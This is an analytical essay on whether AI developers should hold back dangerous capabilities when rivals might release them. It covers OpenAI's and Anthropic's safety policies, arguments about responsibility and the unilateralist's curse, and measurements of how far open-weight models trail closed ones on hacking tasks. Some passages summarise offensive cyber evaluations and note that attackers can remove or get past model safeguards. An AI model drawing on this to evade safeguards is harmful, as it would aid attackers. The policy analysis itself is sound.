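People who say "they will get it anyway" may mean a rival company, a Chinese developer, whoever publishes the next open-weight model, or an attacker, and the arguments apply differently to each.

A developer has most reason to fear losing its place at the frontier to rival companies, because they compete with it for customers and staff. But a rival may restrict the same capability. If OpenAI and Anthropic both limit their models' offensive cyber abilities to vetted users, a criminal can't easily get those abilities from either company, even if one quickly catches up with the other. The risk of misuse depends mostly on the least protected model that has the capability.

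A Chinese developer may be both a commercial rival and a source of power for the Chinese state. Pausing training gives that developer time to catch up, but restricting access to a finished model generally doesn't. Restricting access may even slow the developer down by limiting distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers. Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a long pause in training than against restricted release.

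Open-weight models provide the best support for the claim that withholding is futile, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall downloaded copies. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one at a dangerous task, blocking that task in the closed model mostly inconveniences honest users. However, this applies only to abilities the open-weight model already has, so it does not justify releasing a closed model that can do considerably more.

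Criminals usually don't build frontier models, so they depend on a developer to sell them access, publish the weights or fail to secure the weights. Even a group that Anthropic believed was state-sponsored used Anthropic's own product in the espionage campaign the company reported in November 2025. But a state agency may have enough skilled hackers to manage without the best model, which an amateur often could not do. A restriction can therefore be useful against amateurs even if it does little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

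### What would prove that others have it

US export law has a procedure for judging a similar claim. Manufacturers sometimes argue that an export control is pointless because foreign buyers can get the same item elsewhere. Under Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, which applies to national-security controls, the Commerce Department can make a finding of "foreign availability". It must first determine that a comparable item is available in fact from a non-US source, in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective.

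Officials compare how the items work, how well they perform, how long they last and anything else that was relevant to the original control. A company asking for a finding has to name the foreign products and their makers, and provide evidence such as production or sales figures. A prediction that someone will eventually make the product isn't enough.

The table applies these requirements to AI models. The right-hand column is an adaptation, since the regulations don't set out this test for a developer's release decisions.

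| Requirement | Evidence that an AI developer would need |
|---|---|
| Comparable quality | The other model does about as well on the same tests of the dangerous capability, with the same tools and computing time. |
| Available in fact | The people who might misuse it can use it now, and its safeguards don't stop them. |
| Sufficient quantity | They can afford to run it often enough to do similar damage. |
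| Independent source | The other model doesn't depend on the developer's own weights or answers. |

GPT-5.5 did almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview on the AI Security Institute's practice network. Anthropic could have used this result as evidence that the two models were of comparable quality. To show that restricting Mythos Preview had become pointless, Anthropic would also have needed evidence that criminals could get past GPT-5.5's safeguards and pay for long attacks.

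Export officials usually consider what a country's armed forces can obtain, but an AI developer has to consider individuals too. A government with its own laboratories may have a capability long before a novice can use it. The developer therefore needs to know who has access to the capability.

Even after a finding of foreign availability, the President can keep an export control for a limited time on national-security grounds while the government negotiates with the supplier's country. An AI developer could similarly keep a restriction for a few months while it asks rivals to adopt the same one.

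### Why "eventually" is not enough

Almost every useful technology spreads eventually, so if that were enough reason to release a dangerous capability, no developer would ever have a reason to wait.

Suppose that misuse of a capability causes 10 units of harm a month, and that a rival will release an equally dangerous model in six months. A developer that releases its model now allows 240 units of harm over two years. If it waits until the rival releases, the total is 180, a quarter less. If defenders also use the six months to halve the monthly harm, the total falls to 90.

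But if nobody prepares during the delay, and the harm lasts for two years from whenever the capability first becomes available, waiting only postpones the same 240 units. The value of waiting depends on how long the delay lasts and what people do during it.

Releasing a model may also bring forward the date when others have the capability, so a developer can't treat that date as fixed when deciding whether to release. Rivals can learn that a method works, train on the model's answers, or speed up their own releases to compete.

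### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI and Anthropic both take account of rivals in their policies, but they start from opposite defaults. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires its normal safeguards unless a rival has done something specific. OpenAI must be able to "rigorously confirm" that another frontier developer has developed or released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It could then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if it meets these conditions:

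- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards but not to drop them entirely. OpenAI also couldn't respond to a rival's release of a dangerous biology model by weakening its own cyber protections. Like the export test, the clause requires evidence of something that has already happened.

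Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause when OpenAI published it. The clause could let the least careful company set the standard for everyone. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests, and the two more careful companies both have a clause like OpenAI's. Each might argue that it could weaken its safeguards until they block just over 60%, because attackers can already use the third company's model. The rule against increasing overall risk should prevent this if weaker safeguards would make attacks easier, but each company would judge for itself whether they would.

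OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models when it assesses whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The clause's three conditions do not apply to this judgement, so a rival's behaviour could make a release look more acceptable without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements. OpenAI's planned rewrite of the framework may change these details.

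### Anthropic's old promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Under version 2.2, if a model needed AI Safety Level 3 protections that weren't ready, Anthropic could first use temporary measures that offered the same assurance, such as blocking some answers or switching to a less capable model for certain subjects. If that wasn't enough, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

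Anthropic also promised not to train an equally or more capable model until it had met the Level 3 security standard. It could resume training once it met that standard, even if its protections against misuse by customers were still inadequate. The old policy already treated training and release as separate decisions.

The promise had an exception for competitors. The original 2023 policy limited this to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. GovAI notes that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second version. That version let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including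 its own models, and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

The promise was therefore never unconditional, although many people thought it was. The exception also required less evidence than OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic could act on a forecast of what a rival was about to do.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic remained committed to maintaining Level 3 protections against chemical and biological misuse. It moved some of the more demanding measures, including stronger security against states, into recommendations for the industry. It also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals it calls ambitious but not binding, and promised a Risk Report every three to six months.

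Anthropic also made three commitments that depend on competitors. The table gives them as they stand in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A "highly capable" model is one that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. |
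| Competitors are careful | There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable frontier model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and to delay its own highly capable frontier models as needed until it does. |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | There is strong evidence that the safeguard reduces priority risks significantly more than Anthropic's own, and Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost. | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay. |

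Anthropic's commitments to delay do not require it to do so when a careless competitor is close behind, the situation that worries people most. The second commitment does not apply if there is even one such company, however careful the others are. The commitments also do not cover a model that could help people make biological weapons but falls short of the AI research threshold.

OpenAI needs evidence about a rival before its clause lets it relax its safeguards, while Anthropic needs evidence about its rivals before these commitments require it to delay. Companies reveal little about unreleased models, so both may often lack enough evidence, which would leave OpenAI's safeguards in place and Anthropic under no requirement to delay. Anthropic says it will use its best judgement in uncertain cases.

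If Anthropic judges the risk from AI across the industry to be high but decides to proceed partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must also publish a report explaining its reasoning. The report must analyse competitors' models and safeguards, the benefits of going ahead and the company's efforts to encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals plays a major part in the decision, the report needs approval from the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees some of its safety work.

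Although the change removed a promise, Anthropic can still pause voluntarily. It made this explicit in April 2026, and that November it delayed training and releases after its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down.

### The reasons for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME in February 2026 that stopping model training at the company would not help anyone. He said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead.

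This argument depends partly on a forecast. Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause while others advanced without strong protections. It thought this likely enough to prepare for, though it acknowledged in Version 3.0 that the situation had "not yet arisen". That may be sensible, but a company that relaxes a commitment because of an anticipated danger can't consistently require others to demonstrate a danger before it adds restrictions.

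Karnofsky also wanted the change because he thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement about its own models. If staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the company might have to pause, which would greatly harm it, so they were under pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure. The new policy reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because a company may also be reluctant to admit in a Risk Report that its products are dangerous.

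Karnofsky also described a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its model is safe but can't convince others that it is dangerous. Claude Opus 4 was in this position. Anthropic added protections because it couldn't rule out biological danger, and more than nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thought that a company that paused then would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

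He also considered some of the old goals unrealistic. An achievable goal could make the company work harder, as the Level 3 protections had, but an impossible one might lead staff to waste effort or neglect more useful work. He thought the old policy had worked mainly because managers publicly committed to a goal, so the new Roadmap might achieve much the same without the threat of a pause. The evidence from Level 3 can't settle this, because Anthropic had both a public goal and a promise to pause at the time.

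Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future situations. But he objects to promising one in advance, because he doubts that anyone can specify those situations well enough.

### What Anthropic lost and kept

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the review for GovAI and were giving their own views, at first reacted rather negatively. They thought dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. The old promise would have made such a release embarrassing, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. They don't expect a Risk Report to attract the same attention, even one in which Anthropic admits that the risk is too high.

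Critics also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones. Some people had already lost trust in Anthropic because they believed it had broken its word. Although the new reports reveal more, Anthropic still chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. Its Risk Reports require outside review only in limited circumstances.

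However, Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. It promised to try to match better safeguards at other companies, and its Risk Reports also cover some models that it uses only internally. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever carry out the old promise, and they concluded that being honest about this was better than keeping a commitment the company wouldn't follow. They became more positive overall, but thought the effect of the change would depend on how Anthropic implemented it and how other companies responded.

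That argument is a reasonable defence of replacing a promise Anthropic was unlikely to keep, but a less convincing defence of how little it promised instead. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could have committed to minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or required board approval before releasing especially capable models. Neither commitment would have stopped it from keeping up with its rivals.

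They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since a common rule would bind careless companies too. OpenAI made a similar case in September 2026, saying that international standards would help solve collective action problems and that discussions should cover both open and closed models, according to BusinessToday's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A company that says it can't safely stop alone has little reason to oppose a rule that would make its competitors stop too.

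## The case for restraint even when others go ahead

A developer may have several good, independent reasons to hold back a dangerous model even when it expects a rival to release a similar one. It would be responsible for any harm its own model did, and it might be mistaken in thinking the model safe. Other companies might follow its example, and people might have relied on its promise to stop.

### Responsibility for one's own part

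Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* points out that politicians often defend such sales by saying that the regimes would get the weapons elsewhere. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), using the example of a scientist who can get a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but he says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he doesn't.

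If developers could excuse a release by saying that a rival would have released a similar model anyway, the same excuse would cover almost any wrong act. A hired killer could say that someone else would have taken the job. Many people conclude that scientists are responsible for the weapons they make, even if others would have made them instead. On the same view, a developer whose model helps a criminal attack a hospital shares responsibility for the attack, even if the criminal could have used a rival's model.

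Glover himself disagrees. As a consequentialist, he judges acts by their results, and he thinks the scientist may take the job if refusing it would truly make no difference. But he also thinks people reach that conclusion too easily, and his reasons are useful to anyone arguing that a developer should hold back.

A very small harm is still a harm. Glover imagines 100 bandits who raid a village where 100 people are each eating a plate of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one plate, he has clearly harmed somebody. If each instead takes a single bean from every plate, no villager can notice what any one bandit did, but all the villagers still lose their lunch. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm. Similarly, if ten companies' models together make cyberattacks noticeably more common, each company is responsible for part of the increase, even if nobody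 can detect the effect of its model alone.

People also overlook the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down the job can do something useful instead, makes the work a little less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. These effects can grow through what Glover calls spirals, in which each person who gives up a practice makes others more likely to give it up too. He accepts that an obscure scientist's refusal might change very little, while a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. The leading AI companies are closer to Russell's position, so their restraint could matter a great deal too.

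An AI release also differs from Glover's example. The laboratory has one vacancy, so the other scientist works there instead, but a second AI model is usually available alongside the first. Attackers might prefer the second model because it is cheaper, better at one step or easier to trick. A developer that says "someone else will release it" still has to show that its own model would add nothing.

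Sometimes it may be able to show this, for instance if a free and equally capable model without safeguards is already in wide use. For such cases Glover considers a principle he takes from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn: evil may come into the world, but not through me. He rejects it using an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives but will free nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. Williams thought it was not obvious that the visitor should agree. Glover replies that a visitor who refuses in order to keep his integrity lets nineteen people die whom he could have saved. He says we can admire the character of someone who couldn't bring himself to shoot and still think the decision wrong.

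Fairness gives the developer another reason for restraint. Glover thinks that someone who stops helping to push a car treats the others unfairly, because they have to push harder, but that someone who doesn't vote makes nobody else's vote harder to cast. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, objects that people who care about fairness think it wrong to shirk even when this burdens nobody. A developer that goes ahead can take customers from rivals that are holding back, so it acts unfairly even by Glover's narrower standard. This applies only if some rivals really are holding back.

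The responsibility argument is strong when a release would add to the harm, and even consequentialists can accept it in that case. When a release would add no harm, the argument depends on whether avoiding participation in harm matters in itself, which philosophers have not settled.

### When any one developer can release

A developer that cares only about results still has to allow for errors in its own judgement. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a problem that arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone. If the action is harmful, one person who mistakenly thinks it beneficial is enough to cause the harm.

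If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. The table also shows the opposite mistake, in which every developer holds back a safe model, again assuming that each has a 10% chance of error.

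| Developers | At least one releases a dangerous model | All hold back a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 65% | Almost never |

When many companies can release a capability, a company that is too cautious rarely deprives the world of it, because another will probably provide it. But a single overconfident release can expose everyone to the danger. Opponents of unilateral restraint treat the fact that others could go ahead as a reason to release, but it also means that mistaken caution does less harm to the public, though the cautious company loses sales.

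This can happen even when no one is reckless or greedy. In the model, every developer wants what is best for everyone and overestimates the value of a release as often as it underestimates it. But the most optimistic developer decides for all of them, and the more developers there are, the more likely that one is to be badly wrong.

A developer can correct for this by treating other people's caution as evidence. Suppose it starts by thinking a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and its tests give the right answer 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 90%. If a rival with equally good, independent tests judges the same capability dangerous, the chance falls back to 50%. If a second such rival agrees with the first, it falls to 10%, which means the developer's own test result was probably wrong.

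Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to act on this. The developers could share their evidence or agree to follow a majority vote. If they can't communicate, each could release only if it thinks most of the others would approve. Each could also require stronger evidence as the number of developers grows. In one version of their model, a lone decision-maker should act on any positive estimate, but each of four decision-makers should act only if its estimate is positive by at least the size of a typical error. A company that follows these rules may still believe that its model is safe, but it doesn't release the model on that belief alone.

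Scientists have sometimes held back risky research. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss the risks together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming. Unlike AI companies, however, these scientists were not competing for customers.

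These arguments are much weaker after a rival has released, because restraint can no longer prevent the capability from becoming available. The developer can still avoid adding to the harm, but the unilateralist's curse gives it no further reason to wait. It also shouldn't treat the rival's release as a sign that the capability is safe, because the developer that goes first is likely to be the one that most overestimated its safety.

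The same arithmetic makes a joint pause fragile. If a pause needs all five developers to take part, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, the chance that at least one spoils it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treat spoiling as a version of the unilateralist's curse. A developer that worries about the curse should therefore be as reluctant to reject a pause alone as to release alone.

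The 41% figure shouldn't be taken as an estimate for the AI industry. Companies use many of the same tests and may all miss the same danger, in which case the chance would be closer to 10%. But they also earn money from releases, so they are more likely to err towards releasing than the well-meaning decision-makers in the model.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse does not affect every group that makes decisions this way, because rational people who know they can be wrong already act more cautiously. That is right, but it only helps when the people deciding actually are that cautious. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises the more troubling objection that a good deal of historical progress came from people who ignored their peers. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably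 have lost a vote among those with access to them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from a push towards acting alone. Neither reply would persuade someone who thinks AI companies are already too timid, but few people on either side of this dispute think that.

### Leading by example

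Restraint might also change what rivals do. Dario Amodei calls Anthropic's version of this idea the "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explains that a company shows a responsible practice is possible, then uses "market-like forces" to make other companies want it too. He says the term does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media, he says, sometimes have a similar effect. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better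 if companies share detailed analyses of risk.

This is plausible for practices that recruits care about and that rivals can copy without giving up much. It works less well for a long pause. An engineer who wants to work on the most capable models may prefer a company that is still building them, so a company that pauses could lose the recruits through whom it hoped to influence others. Amodei is also a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and he gives no figures, so the best test of his account is what rivals have done.

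Amodei admits that the strategy has "a real tension", because a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the field by staying ahead. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, but concedes that it has made many mistakes. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he now wants companies to slow down. His argument therefore supports restraint that a company can manage while staying near the front.

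Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing on capability as well as safety. Rivals may copy its safety practices, but they also try to match its models. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so he thinks better practices don't make up for speeding up the capability race. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei acknowledges in a footnote. If so, a company can give up some of its lead and still have some influence.

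Mowshowitz likes the recruiting method but sees a small flaw. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they came for its safety practices whether or not that is true, and rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about safety. He expects the effects to be good anyway, just as a useful safeguard would help even if a company adopted it because of a misunderstanding.

A lot depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. If they would have built the same models on the same schedule anyway, the better practices are pure gain. But if Anthropic's products attract investment and push rivals to hurry, everyone has less time to prepare, and that loss has to be weighed against the gain. Setting an example through restraint, rather than through careful progress, avoids this problem because a company that delays a model gives its rivals nothing new to match.

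### Promises that people can rely on

A capability threshold is most useful to outsiders if they can predict what the company will do on reaching it. This matters to people deciding whether to work there, governments deciding whether to regulate and rivals deciding whether to hold back. They particularly need to know what the company will do when it has a lot to lose by stopping, since otherwise it will often stop without having promised to. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point after Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, writing that the purpose of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable.

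Suppose a rival would like to pause, but only if it is at least 80% sure that the leading company will pause too. The leading company has promised to, but it keeps such promises only when it would lose little by doing so, and there is a 50% chance that this is such a case. The rival can be only 50% sure, so it goes ahead, even though both companies might have preferred a joint pause.

A fixed threshold also gives people a definite moment to react. Chris Painter of METR worried that, without one, danger might build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

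Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accuses Anthropic of breaking important promises that people had relied on, and of making it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other in the future. He acknowledges that the policy allowed exceptions and revisions, but says that the company presented these as being for emergencies and that it now declines to hold back unless others do too.

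His evidence mostly concerns what employees told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic staff told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. In one written exchange, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read the policy. Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that the company would never move them. Ó hÉigeartaigh says that Anthropic and its staff used the policy's apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider regulation.

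One employee, Drake Thomas, partly agreed. He wrote that the text of the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments seem far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. But he thought Hubinger's exchange was a bad example, and said that Anthropic does follow whatever policy is in force. That is reassuring about the present, but the company could still change the policy before it reaches a threshold it might meet in two years.

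In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. But he says a voluntary pause was not a main purpose of such policies when he helped develop the idea in 2023. He wanted the policies to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the risks. He considers the old commitments a design mistake and says he would have proposed a much less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat later changes as dishonourable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post doubted that Karnofsky had been consistent, citing Karnofsky's earlier report in favour of if-then commitments.

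Karnofsky doubts that a company can choose the right commitments years ahead, and he warns that rigid ones can backfire. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose, and a burdensome rule with little benefit can turn people against safety work in general. He gives security as a possible example. Anthropic's policy led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many duller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

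This is a good argument against detailed commitments about methods. It is less convincing against a commitment to stop when the danger is too great, since that can leave the choice of safeguards open. Karnofsky's aims also conflict. He says policies can push companies to act because falling short of a public standard is embarrassing, but he also wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that it is bad. If a company that is about to miss a standard can lower it without embarrassment, the standard puts little pressure on anyone. Mowshowitz says public anger was what enforced the old policy.

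The two sides disagree less than this suggests about what Anthropic should do now. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking its promise. Mowshowitz agrees, and thanks Anthropic for announcing the change openly instead of waiting until it needed to break the policy. He says almost nobody wants the company to carry out a pause that makes no sense just because it promised to, but he objects to Anthropic still using the word "committed" for plans it may revise.

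In April 2026 Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic delayed a large training run that November, but nobody could have counted on this beforehand, so its policy would not have helped a rival decide that summer whether to slow down. Others could plan better around a modest promise that a company will keep, such as a fixed period of outside testing before each major release, than around a promise to stop that it later withdraws.

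### If the careful developer falls behind

All these arguments are hardest to defend when a careful developer stops, a careless one takes the lead, and its habits become normal for the industry. Anthropic cited this fear when it dropped its promise to pause.

Whether restraint then makes matters worse depends on how much the careful company was speeding up the race. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 4% if the careful company leads and 6% if the careless one does. If the careful company's presence also adds 3 percentage points by making everyone hurry, the risk is 7% with it in the race and 6% without it, so it should drop back. If its presence adds only 1 point, the risk with it in the race is 5%, so it should stay. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a company that wants to stay has an incentive to guess that its own effect on the pace is small.

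It can also misjudge the rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that a nuclear chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom and colleagues, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, though he may have been right to act on what he knew in 1939.

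People who favour restraint can point to such errors, but sometimes there really will be a careless rival close behind. Those who argue from responsibility then have to accept that the total harm may be greater than if the careful developer had stayed in front, and that others will suffer so that the developer can avoid doing wrong itself. Glover objects to this, and a consequentialist will not accept it. Those who argue from the unilateralist's curse accept that waiting achieves much less once a rival has released the same capability. Those who hope to lead by example accept that few may imitate a company that is far behind.

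A company bound by a commitment will sometimes stop when stopping turns out to be pointless, and lose money, staff and influence as a result. People who value binding commitments accept some of these losses because no one would have relied on a promise with an exception for every case where keeping it hurt the company. But they need not defend a promise as broad as Anthropic's old one. Habryka thinks Anthropic should stop building more capable models and campaign for a general pause, but not because of its old policy. He argues that a company that stopped for that reason would look as if it had sabotaged itself with a careless promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

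## How soon others catch up and what a delay buys

How much a developer achieves by holding a model back depends on how long rivals need to catch up. A year could give software companies, hospitals and governments time to prepare, but two weeks would probably achieve little. In 2026, researchers found that the best open-weight models were about three to seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test, while one closed rival came close to a leading model within weeks.

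### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when the best closed model was last at the same score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model at the time was not clearly ahead of it. The average gap was four months.

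That figure depends on what counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI re-estimated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. When the researchers instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the gap grew to six months. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Five months earlier, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored about 153.5, but either score could be off by several points. Kimi K2.6 was therefore still behind Gemini 3 Pro under the stricter rule, though it may have caught up under the looser one.

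Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train harder for the public ones, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post whose authors run their own private benchmark, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that people who test open models through outside hosting companies may get a degraded version, which makes the models look further behind than they are.

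The gap also depends on which open model is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On December 3, 2026, he put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. The smaller gap matters more for misuse because attackers can choose the better model.

### The gap in hacking ability

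The gap between models in one dangerous skill can be larger or smaller than the gap in their general scores. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on practice networks such as "The Last Ones". *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an Epoch AI index of cyber ability.

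| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, practice network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI, practice network | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
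| Lee and Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | The closed frontier at the time | 6 to 7 months |

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, developed GLM-5.2.

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so open developers seem to be catching up. But its newer comparisons are with closed models from before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large jumps, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat those jumps as quickly. It treats the practice networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few networks. A model that stalls partway through a network may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or may be bad at following a long plan. AISI also made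 no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably overstated the gap slightly.

Later tests differ more on how far open models trail closed ones. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, had models try to break into two simulated corporate systems. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing WIRED, reports that an OpenAI model available only to vetted users met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. On the harder system, where the models had to move from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. The security firm Hacktron gave five models a working attack based on October's PHP flaws and asked them to adapt it to a new target. According to Hacktron's *php2shell*, both closed models succeeded in under seven hours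 and all three open ones failed.

So open models may be close behind on fairly standard operations and much further behind on the hardest ones. A developer deciding whether to restrict an ability needs to know the gap for that ability, and none of these tests measures the gap in biology.

Price also matters. One attempt at AISI's practice network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though repetition doesn't help with a step the model can never complete.

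### How a lead shrinks

A rival can shorten a lead by distilling the leader's model. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, Mowshowitz asserts that Z.ai made GLM-5.2 by distilling Claude. He also treats a distilled model's benchmark scores as an upper limit on how good it is, because such models generalise less well to unfamiliar work.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may work less well for restricted abilities. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, which was better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits but far behind the leading US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. This would make sense if the closed models had refused to write exploits, because there would have been no such answers to train on. A developer that blocks a dangerous ability may therefore keep its lead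 in that ability longer than its general lead.

Theft of the weights would end the lead at once, because the thief would also get the abilities the developer had blocked for customers. The measured gaps don't account for theft, because they show how long rivals took to catch up when, as far as anyone knows, they had to build their own models.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it commercially (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Instead, it gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme named Project Glasswing.

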